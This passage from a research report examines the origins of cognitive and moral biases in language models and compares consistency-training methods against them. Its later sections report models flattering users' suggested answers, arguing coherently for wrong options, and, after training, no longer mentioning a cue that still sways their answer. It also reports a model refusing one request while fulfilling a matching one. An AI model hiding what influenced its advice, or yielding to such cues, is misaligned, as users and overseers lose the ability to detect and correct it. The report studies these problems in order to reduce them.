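The evidence is limited to one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning. The pretrained version's results are also hard to interpret, because a model that has only learned to continue text might answer questions almost at random and seem unbiased for that reason.

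### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers started with two pretrained base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data and methods are public. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's had used Flan, a much larger collection of instructions with answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each collection, a method they call cross-tuning. If the fine-tuning data determine the biases, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases. If pretraining determines them, models built from the same base model should have similar biases.

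They trained each combination three times, which gave them twelve models. Each run used a different random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt containing a trigger. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget the model would assign to a purpose, with or without first asking whether it would be more than 74 percent. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and positive scores meant a shift in the direction of the human bias.

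Treating each model's 32 scores as coordinates places models with similar biases close together. On average, models with different base models were 12 percent further apart than models with the same one, while models with different fine-tuning data were only 4 percent further apart than models with the same data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in six models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

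The scores below, averaged over the three seeds, show the pattern for individual biases. Belief bias, measured here on valid arguments, is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu-2 data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
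| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Belief bias and the framing effect changed a lot with the base model but hardly at all with the fine-tuning data. Status quo bias, the closest of the 32 biases to omission bias, doesn't show this pattern. OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53 and −0.44 with two of the seeds and 0.27 with the third, so chance during training could reverse the bias.

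Even the overall pattern is fairly weak. On a standard measure of how well a grouping separates the models, where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text the models learned from. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used only a small part of Flan. This may have affected the results for the framing effect. The original version of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.44, about as high as the OLMo models, but the cheaper versions averaged 0.11.

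### How both findings can be right

Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning to see whether fine-tuning brings out the biases. Itzhak and colleagues compared models that had all been fine-tuned to see what explains the differences between them. Both findings can hold because a bias could appear only after fine-tuning and still depend mainly on the base model.

Before fine-tuning, for example, neither OLMo nor T5 had much belief bias, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 on valid arguments. After their developers' own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The fine-tuning data does not seem to explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, because when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, OLMo's score stayed negative and T5's stayed positive. They attribute such results to a latent bias, a tendency that a model acquires in pretraining and that fine-tuning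 reveals, strengthens or weakens.

Llama 3.1 might have acquired a latent omission bias in the same way, and chatbot training might then have brought it out while Centaur's training left it hidden. This is only a hypothesis, because neither experiment measured a latent bias directly. A simpler possibility is that chatbot training created the bias by rewarding cautious answers.

The swapping experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. Most of its 32 biases concern business decisions, such as how to allocate a budget, and none is a moral omission bias or a yes–no bias. Its fine-tuning also used sample answers for the models to imitate, whereas Maier's criticism concerns people's ratings. Imitating answers may mostly preserve what a model learned in pretraining, while training on ratings may add new biases. To find out, researchers could fine-tune two pretrained models on each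 other's ratings data, with several seeds, and then give them paired tests for both biases. Three seeds might not be enough, because status quo bias varied so much from one seed to the next.

In Lee's comparison of model sizes, one of the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 has more than four times the omission bias of the other. If Meta fine-tuned both in much the same way, fine-tuning alone can't easily explain the gap. The base model would have to matter too, perhaps only through its ability to recognise that both versions of a dilemma describe the same choice.

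### Which biases are inherited?

A model inherits a bias if people have the bias and the model learned it from their writing. Sharing a bias with people doesn't show that a model inherited it, because the model could have acquired it another way.

Yes–no bias does not meet this definition. People in Cheung's studies did not show it, and it appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained one. Human raters may still have caused it by preferring answers that sound cautious, but then the model would have learned what people like to hear rather than how they judge. Luna's tendency to affirm is further evidence against inheritance, since it shows that two models trained largely on human writing can lean in opposite directions.

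Omission bias is a better candidate for inheritance, because people do have it. But the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 did not show it, and neither did Centaur, which was trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. It is therefore too early to say that models inherited the bias. At most, the evidence suggests that chatbot training may have amplified a tendency from human writing.

The evidence for inheritance is strongest for the framing effect, which is well documented in people and, in the swapping experiment, depended much more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. But the scenarios were about management, and the original T5's high score leaves some doubt. Nobody has traced where in training the effects of retelling a story arise.

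The origin of a bias matters because it suggests where to intervene. If ratings create the yes–no bias, developers could show raters both versions of a question and reward only consistent answers, which would be far cheaper than pretraining a new model. If a bias comes from pretraining, changing the ratings may only hide it, and later fine-tuning for another purpose could bring it back. Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracking biases during pretraining and removing the training examples that contribute to them.

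Nobody designed Flan or Tulu-2 to remove biases, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave biases from pretraining in place. Fine-tuning that directly targets a bias might work much better, but the developer would first have to decide which differences between two cases the model should ignore.

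## Which differences between cases should a moral judgment ignore?

Every method of training a bias out of a model requires a list of features that the model should ignore. Developers who want the model to respond alike to two prompts have to decide which pairs of prompts deserve the same response, and those who add altered copies of training examples have to decide which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. Deciding that a feature makes no moral difference is itself a moral judgment, so people can disagree about what belongs on the list.

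Lee and colleagues describe a model that advises going ahead with surgery that is already booked, but advises against booking the same surgery if it isn't. In this example, the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases, so the booking should not matter. In real life, however, a booking often means that a doctor has examined the patient and recommended the operation, and a good adviser would take that into account.

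### From the order of options to luck

Hardly anyone thinks a moral judgment should depend on the order of two options or on how the same facts are worded. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied to have the difference between cash and credit prices called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge", although customers would pay the same either way.

These features are uncontested because people who see both versions usually agree that nothing has changed. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, gives an example. Most people prefer a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. But when they are offered a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they can choose either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45, most say they would take the $30. The overall chances are the same in both versions, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and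 anyone who does the multiplication can see that the two answers conflict.

Other features are harder to dismiss.

| Feature | Example | Reason to ignore it | Reason to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or allowing | Killing a person, or letting one die | Somebody dies either way | People may have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped |
| Closeness to the victim | A child drowning in front of you, or one dying abroad | Both children need help equally | People may owe more to those around them |
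| Identified or statistical victims | One trapped miner, or one expected death among a thousand miners | One life is at stake either way | The trapped miner faces near-certain death, and each of the thousand a small risk |
| Luck | A drunk driver hits a tree, or a girl | Both drivers made the same choice | One driver has killed a child |

A single label can also cover several features. "Closeness" could mean physical distance or a family tie, and a model trained to ignore both would advise parents to treat their own children like strangers. Luck may matter for some questions and not others. Baron holds that a decision is no worse because it happened to turn out badly, which seems right about the quality of the decision. But the driver who hit the girl has an obligation to her family that the other driver does not have.

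### The case for calling it a bias

The distinction between acting and allowing is the most important contested feature for this report, because so much of the evidence about models concerns omission bias. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, acknowledge that people often keep preferring omissions when they are fully aware of doing so. Unlike with the gamble, then, we can't call the preference a bias on the grounds that people are breaking their own rules. Baron and Ritov call it a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals.

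In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested the preference with a story about John, a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. John's intentions and knowledge are the same in both. Baron and Ritov report that 10 of 33 participants judged John worse for recommending the dressing, and nobody judged him worse for staying silent. The experimenters explicitly assume that such cases don't differ morally, so the experiment can't show whether the ten were mistaken.

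Spranca and colleagues do argue for the assumption. They accept that harmful acts usually deserve more blame than harmful omissions, because acts usually involve more malice and effort, while omissions often result from ignorance. But when those differences are absent, they think people who still blame the act more are stretching a useful rule too far, like a student who learns the formula for the area of a parallelogram and applies it to a trapezoid. They also cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that acts differ from omissions in how many different movements would have led to the same result. It is hard to see why that number should matter morally. John, for example, had only a few ways of recommending the dressing and countless ways of not preventing the order.

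Baron adds an argument from the Golden Rule. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000. A girl who wants to live has reason to want you to vaccinate her and no reason to want you to treat harm from the vaccine as worse than harm from the disease, since that would double her risk of dying. Everyone else is in the same position, so everyone has reason to favour a rule that ignores the distinction. In Baron's experiments, presenting this argument largely eliminated people's reluctance to vaccinate.

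The argument is convincing about vaccines, but it extends less clearly to other cases. The vaccine lowers the risk to the same child it might harm, whereas many moral dilemmas involve harming one person to help others. Baron also asks us to set aside our existing moral rules and consider only which rules would serve people's goals. This is meant to avoid assuming the conclusion, but someone who thinks morality is about more than achieving goals will not accept the starting point.

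### The case for a real difference

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares two cases in which five patients live and one person dies. In the first, doctors give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose, and a sixth who needs all of it dies. In the second, they kill someone and use the body to save the five. Most people accept the first and are appalled by the second. Foot argues that this is because the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. In the first case the doctors only choose between helping one person and helping five, but in the second they injure one person to help others. Foot allows that the difference sometimes disappears, as when a parent who lets a child starve may be as bad as one who poisons the child.

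Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a similar view based on rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the central argument is that your body would in effect belong to the community if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose. For it to be yours, your say over what happens to it must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs. This right depends on your wishes, so it no longer applies if you consent. The girl has every reason to agree to the vaccine, so Quinn could approve of it, and Baron's best example does not count against Quinn's view.

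Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn gives no reason to build rights around this particular distinction. One could also give people strong rights over the upper half of their bodies and weak ones over the lower half. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to supply the reason. In her example, Bob will die of a snake bite unless he reaches a hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man, Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then arrive too late. In another, the boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get through only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first version but may not push the boulder in the second. On Woollard's account, something belongs to a person only if it is protected from both the actions and the needs of others. Pushing the boulder would intrude on Victor's body, and a duty to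 stop the rolling boulder would intrude on what belongs to Bob.

James Rachels's best-known argument against the distinction between killing and letting die compares two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Smith and Jones seem equally wicked, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replies that this assumes a feature that makes a difference in one case must make a difference in every case. If Kagan is right, a developer can't show that a feature is irrelevant by finding one pair of cases in which it makes no difference, and a list of features to always ignore may be the wrong kind of list.

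### What reversing the default settles

A tester who reverses the default doesn't have to decide whether the deer should be put down, but still has to assume that acting and not acting are morally equivalent.

Frances Kamm imagines a trolley heading for five people, with a lever that would send it towards five others. She thinks it is clear that a bystander must not pull the lever. The bystander still must not pull it if the trolley is heading for the second group instead. A reversed-default test would classify these two answers as omission bias, because the answer is "no" whichever group would die. The test is arguably meant for people who prefer one of the outcomes, but in a difficult dilemma a judge may also find them about equally good, and then doing nothing may be a reasonable way to break the tie.

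In other cases, the distinction between doing and allowing does not justify answering "no" twice, because it differs from the distinction between action and inaction. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Woollard describes the reverse case. Your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop the payment. You have acted, but you have only allowed the villagers to die.

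A paired test could use two versions of this case. In one, the accountant asks whether to send the money, and in the other, the accountant will send it unless you object. On Woollard's account, keeping the money merely allows harm in both versions. Someone who goes with the default in each version can't defend this by saying that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They would have to argue that action and inaction differ morally in themselves, a distinction Woollard says common-sense morality also accepts.

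A developer could therefore look for pairs like the accountant's, where fewer people would object to ignoring the default. But sorting the pairs would itself require judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral opinion of a behaviour affected whether they called it doing or allowing.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is another way to question a preference without first settling the right answer. It targets a preference for the status quo, which often, but not always, coincides with inaction. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment in which keeping things as they were required action, and participants favoured letting them change.

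The test can be applied to advice about caring for a parent. Suppose a man spends six hours a week looking after his father.

1. Ask the model whether he should spend somewhat more time. Suppose it advises against this because the results would be worse overall.
2. Ask separately whether he should spend somewhat less. Suppose it advises against this too.
3. The two answers together imply that six hours is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than slightly more or slightly less.
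4. Ask for a reason to think so. If there is no good reason, we should suspect status quo bias.

The third step matters because a quantity such as hours per week can have many values, and usually only a few are local optima. It would be a coincidence if the man had chosen one of them, unless, for example, he and his sister worked out the hours carefully last month.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several reasons why it might be best to leave a quantity as it is. Evolution may have set it at a good level, as with the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of changing it may outweigh the benefit, which is why the United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. The change may also risk large losses for a small expected gain. Some people hold that we have duties only to those who will exist whatever we do, so creating people with better lives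 would not count in favour of a change.

Because intuitions about costs and risks may be biased, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Adding more poison to prevent the rise would be absurd. Anyone who welcomes the rise accepts the same result that the treatment would have produced without the poison. They therefore have a strong reason to think the treatment would have been good from the start, even after accounting for costs and risks.

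Neither test rules out every preference for the status quo. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit but require new clothes, buildings and vehicles. Someone could reasonably oppose both this proposal and one to make everyone shorter.

One objection to the method is that it needs a quantity that can go up or down, while many moral dilemmas, including the deer case, offer only two choices. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. A critic may also think that some things deserve protection because they already exist. For example, people usually keep an old friend even if they could find a slightly better one, and few would call that a bias.

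The double reversal test also can't settle the dispute between Baron and Foot. Giving people the treatment in a world without poison actively raises their intelligence, while leaving the water alone allows their intelligence to rise. Bostrom and Ord recognise this difference but confine their argument to consequences. A person who thinks the difference matters could consistently accept the rise and reject the treatment.

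### Two ways to get the list wrong

One mistake a developer can make is to leave a feature off the list of those the model should ignore. If nobody lists the booking in the surgery example, the model may keep recommending surgery for one patient and staying at home for another with the same illness.

The other mistake is to include a morally relevant feature among those the model should ignore. Suppose two equally ill neighbours need a lift to hospital at the same time, and you can take only one. Last week you promised to take the first. A developer who looks only at the medical outcomes might treat the promise as irrelevant, write a second version in which you promised the other neighbour, and train the model to recommend the same person in both. The model would learn to disregard promises, although the promise is the best reason for choosing one neighbour over the other.

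Features that matter can look like trivial details. In another of Woollard's examples, a parked car stands between the boulder and Victor, and Bob drives it away to get to hospital. Woollard says that Bob merely allows Victor to die if the car is Bob's, but does Victor harm if the car is Victor's. The two stories may differ by a single word, like the small edits that researchers use to check whether a model is stable.

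If the developer builds ordinary paired tests from its own list of features to ignore, the tests won't reveal mistakes in that list. A feature missing from the list would go untested, and if a feature were wrongly included, its test would reward the model for ignoring it. The developer needs examples from people who didn't help write the list, including pairs of cases in which the answer should change.

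Baron argues that psychologists who leave an error in people's reasoning unchallenged allow it to continue, but those who "correct" sound reasoning make it worse and lose credibility. He still thinks that waiting for complete confidence would mean never acting. Acting without it is reasonable when readers can reject the advice. A developer who changes a model's weights has more reason for caution, because a mistake would affect every user who asks a similar question, and because training can also make a model less responsive to useful cues.

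### Who draws up the list?

In practice, researchers and AI companies choose which features a moral judgment should ignore, often without describing this as a moral decision. Lee and colleagues used a panel of five simulated philosophers, which they warn does not represent the traditions authoritatively. The panel also did not choose which feature to test, because the researchers had already chosen the default, following Cheung and colleagues.

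Moral theories disagree about which differences a moral judgment should ignore. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, would generally ignore the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Foot, Quinn and Woollard would not, at least as a general rule. A company that trains its model to ignore this difference everywhere has sided with the utilitarians on this question, even if it never tells the model which outcomes to prefer.

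Which differences a model should ignore may also depend on whether it is acting or giving advice. Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's rights just as a person can, so reasons against harm that rest on the victim's status would apply to machines too. Reasons that rest on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. When a model only gives advice, however, the person it advises is the one who acts, and both kinds of reason may matter to them.

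A cautious developer could train a model to ignore only features that are morally irrelevant under all the main theories, such as the order of options. This would leave most omission bias in place. A developer could go further by deciding for each dilemma whether the model should ignore the difference between acting and allowing. Lee's panel answered both versions of every dilemma, and the researchers discarded those on which all five roles gave the same pair of answers. If every role, including the Kantian, favours the same outcome under both defaults, then the difference doesn't matter in that dilemma, even under theories where it sometimes can. Discarded dilemmas of this kind might be better training material than the contested ones the researchers kept.

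The roles' answers came from a language model that may itself have an omission bias, so human philosophers with different views should check them. The discarded dilemmas may also contain few examples of omission bias to correct, since the eight main models answered "no" twice on only about 12 percent of the dilemmas that Lee and colleagues did not select. For the contested dilemmas, a developer could train the model to tell users when its advice depends on whether they would be acting or allowing something to happen, and let them decide how much that matters.

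## How does consistency training work, and how much bias does it remove?

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore features that the developer has decided should not affect its moral judgments. Developers usually teach models by showing them good answers, but people disagree about which answers to many moral dilemmas are good, and consistency training doesn't require an agreed answer. The developer adds a bias trigger to a clean prompt to make a cued prompt, then trains the model to respond similarly to both. The target is usually the model's own response to the clean prompt.

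Researchers have developed consistency training mainly to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's stated view or interest. Their tests use multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and logic, with a cue such as "I think the answer is B". These tests measure sycophancy rather than moral bias, and they show what the method can do under favourable conditions, where deleting the cue leaves a clean prompt and researchers can use an answer key to check whether the model has got better or worse.

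### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue, tell it to reason step by step, and keep the whole response.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as a remark that the user favours B.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the kept response when it gets the cued question.

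Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which here is:

- loss = −log P(kept response | cued prompt), added up over all training examples

The loss is low when the model, given the cue, still assigns a high probability to the response it wrote without the cue. The cue is random, so it sometimes points to the correct option. If it always pointed to a wrong one, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the user's opinion would still influence the answer.

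Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples with one kind of cue, in which a user suggests an answer. They phrased the suggestion in dozens of ways and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They tested the model on new sets of questions, with the trained cue and with eight others. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on clean prompts and its own responses to them.

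For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
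| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marking a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

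The effect of the trained cue fell by 86 percent, and the average effect of the eight untrained cues fell by 37 percent. Some of this came from the extra training alone, since the same effects fell by 28 and 12 percent in the control. The improvement on untrained cues is still encouraging, because developers cannot anticipate every cue that users will give. Varying the wording of the trained cue helped a lot. With only one wording, the average effect of the untrained cues fell by 20 percent.

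The failures matter most for moral bias because they involve option order and wording, two of its main triggers. Chua and colleagues tested order by asking the model which of two texts was better and then swapping them. The training made almost no difference to the effect of order. They suggest that order is difficult because the prompt contains no extra text that the model could learn to ignore. To test wording, they gave the model ten rewordings of each question and measured how much its answers varied. The score, where zero means the same answer every time, was 1.01 before training and 1.10 afterwards, and the control did no better. They did not train the model on either trigger, so the results show only that learning to resist a user's suggestion does not carry over to order or wording.

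Consistency training also made GPT-3.5 less likely to argue coherently for a wrong answer that the cue pointed to. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to exam questions and found that such arguments made up 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses before the training and 15.1 percent after it. Someone who read only the response could easily miss the cue's influence, and this would be an even greater problem in ethics, where there is often no agreed answer to check the argument against.

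The training had small drawbacks. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, about the same as in the control. On some unusual tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, so the model may have become slightly too likely to ignore what users write.

### Matching the model's internal activations

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every word or fragment it reads. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to have the same activations with and without the cue. They call this activation consistency training:

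- loss = average of ‖activations on the cued prompt − original model's activations on the clean prompt‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, and the average covers all layers and the words that both prompts share at the end. Irpan and colleagues first tried including earlier words, but training became unstable.

A preliminary experiment gave the researchers reason to expect the method to work. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B a cued prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent normally. Activation consistency training is meant to make the model produce such activations by itself.

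Irpan and colleagues compared this method with Chua's on five Google models. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Untrained | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
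| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods do about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room for improvement. Chua's method reduced its sycophantic answers from 14.0 to 10.8 percent, a little under a quarter, while the gain from activation training was within the margin of error. Gemini's accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3 percent to 89.1 with Chua's method and 87.8 with activation training. These reductions in sycophancy are not directly comparable with Chua's 86 percent, because Irpan and colleagues also counted wrong answers that the model would have chosen without the cue.

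Fine-tuning Gemini on target responses from the older GPT-3.5, rather than its own, reduced its accuracy on clean questions to 66.4 percent and made it more sycophantic than before. Using the model's own responses also makes updates easier. If a developer changes its guidelines for how the model should behave, it can generate new targets from the updated model instead of rewriting a dataset.

### Learning from the model's current answers

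Chua's method generates all the target responses before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on such a fixed set tend to memorise its surface features. Their alternative begins with two copies of a model. The "teacher" never changes and sees the clean prompt. The "student" sees the cued prompt and writes a response, and the teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. For every word, the training compares:

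- difference = log P(word | student, cued prompt) − log P(word | teacher, clean prompt)

A positive difference means the student is more likely than the teacher to write the word, perhaps because of the cue, so training makes the word less likely. The student writes new responses at every step, so it gets corrections for its current mistakes.

Han and colleagues tested three models on 6,000 exam questions in which the user promoted a wrong answer. On average, the untrained models gave that answer 15.4 percent of the time. Chua's method lowered the figure to 11.2 percent and on-policy training to 8.1 percent. Some of the remaining errors would occur even without the user's cue. When Han and colleagues counted only the increase that the cue caused, on-policy training reduced it by 76 to 85 percent, depending on the model, compared with 36 to 72 percent for Chua's method.

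On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests after training with Chua's method, but at most about 7 after on-policy training. But on-policy training takes more compute, because the student has to write new responses throughout training.

### Rewarding equal rates

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a cue may only change how often it gives a particular one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train on these rates directly. They sample 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued prompt, and count how many choose the option that the cue points to. Each response to the cued prompt then earns a reward:

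- reward = −(*p* − *r*) × (*T* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of responses to the cued prompt that choose the cued option, and *r* is the share for the clean prompt. *T* is 1 if the response being scored chooses that option and 0 otherwise. Suppose *p* is 0.40 and *r* is 0.05. A response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Training makes highly rewarded responses more likely, so *p* falls towards *r*, and every reward is zero when the two are equal.

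Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with Chua's method on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on very hard questions with that cue and five others. Chua's method worked better on the trained cue. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching produced a significant improvement with gpt-oss-20b. Chua's method made that model more likely to stick to a wrong answer that had been inserted as if it were the model's own.

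Rate matching needed only 64 questions, while Chua's method needed about 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching takes more computing power because it requires 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in total.

### Models that stop mentioning the cue

Imran and colleagues also checked whether responses mentioned the cue when it had changed the model's answer. After training with Chua's method, both models mentioned it much less often, even for cues not used in training. The control models did not show this drop, so the consistency objective was responsible. Chua and colleagues had found weak evidence of the same effect in GPT-3.5, which mentioned the user's suggestion in 4 percent of the biased responses they checked before training and in none afterwards.

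The drop occurs because the model wrote the target response without seeing a cue, so the target never mentions one. Training therefore discourages every mention of the cue, including an honest one such as "You said you prefer B, but the evidence favours D." The model can lower its loss by not mentioning the cue, even if the cue still affects its answer.

Rate matching rewards a model only for which option it chooses, not for the rest of its response. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue in either model, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less. The measure was broad and counted any text that would make no sense without the cue as a mention.

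This kind of loss could do harm when a model gives moral advice. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and adds that all his friends agree with him, and their opinion leads the model to take his side. He can discount the advice if the response discloses that influence, but if it discusses only the facts of the quarrel, neither he nor anyone checking the model can tell that his friends' opinion affected it.

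Showing that a model follows a cue less often is therefore not enough. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods to see what the models had learned. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### The closest experiments to moral bias

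No published experiment appears to have trained a model directly against omission bias. Lee and colleagues left that for future work. *SWAY* (2026), which measured sycophancy in moral judgments among other things, also left training for future work, but it proposes fine-tuning models on pairs of prompts that contain opposite assumptions.

Some researchers have trained models on related problems. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on preferred and rejected answers to stop them from siding with users in personal matters, and tested them partly on posts from "Am I the Asshole?". A comparison model trained to be neutral still accepted the user's description of the situation and validated the user's feelings, even when the user described an intention to cause harm. Training a model to take no side may therefore leave it just as dependent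 on how the user tells the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on moral arguments sided with narrators about as often as it had before training.

The experiment most like a moral paired test is about politics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) found that models often treat matching requests about the left and the right differently. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam. Neither request is a clean version of the other, so the researchers could not simply use the response to one as the training target for the other.

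For each topic, the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning response as reference points. Another model scored each new response from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and responses in the middle earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score to keep the model from earning a high reward with evasive answers. They also trained the model separately to give full answers to requests from either side.

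Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent on a measure of balanced treatment and from 51.6 to 95.1 percent on helpfulness. The best of the leading models that Phan and colleagues tested scored 47.4 percent on balanced treatment and 87.6 percent on helpfulness.

The training also changed moral judgments it had not targeted. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes affecting different groups and calculated how much it valued the lives of each. Before training, it valued the lives of every non-white group in the test well below white lives. Afterwards, it valued the lives of all four groups much more equally. Differences between political orientations, religions and public figures also shrank. Hardly anyone would defend valuing a life less because of the person's race, so this is a reduction in moral bias. However, the result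 comes from one model and does not show whether similar training would reduce omission bias.

Rewarding the middle position also makes more sense in politics than in most moral dilemmas. A company may reasonably want its chatbot to be equally critical of the left and the right, but in the deer case we have no reason to think the best advice lies halfway between killing the animal and leaving it.

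### The deer has no clean prompt

Suppose we ask a model many times whether it will have its friend euthanize the injured deer, and it answers "yes" 20 percent of the time. We then tell it that the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and ask whether it will stop the friend. It answers "yes" 10 percent of the time. Its answers therefore lead to euthanasia 20 percent of the time when the friend waits to be asked and 90 percent of the time when the friend will act unless stopped.

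To use Chua's method, a developer would have to decide which prompt is clean. With an exam question, we can delete "I think the answer is B" and still have a complete question. We cannot delete the default from the deer story, because something has to happen if the decision-maker does nothing. The developer's choice of clean prompt would therefore largely determine the model's answer about the deer. If the developer chooses the version with the waiting friend, which may seem like the normal case, and the model learns to favour the same outcome as in that version, training fixes support for euthanasia at 20 percent. Choosing the other version fixes it at 90 percent.

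Imran and colleagues designed rate matching so that it can work without a clean prompt, though they have not tested it this way. Their formula can compare each rate with the average of all the rates. For the deer, the average is (20 + 90) ÷ 2 = 55 percent, and training would pull both rates towards it. They could also use the lowest rate as the target, but this would again lock in 20 percent.

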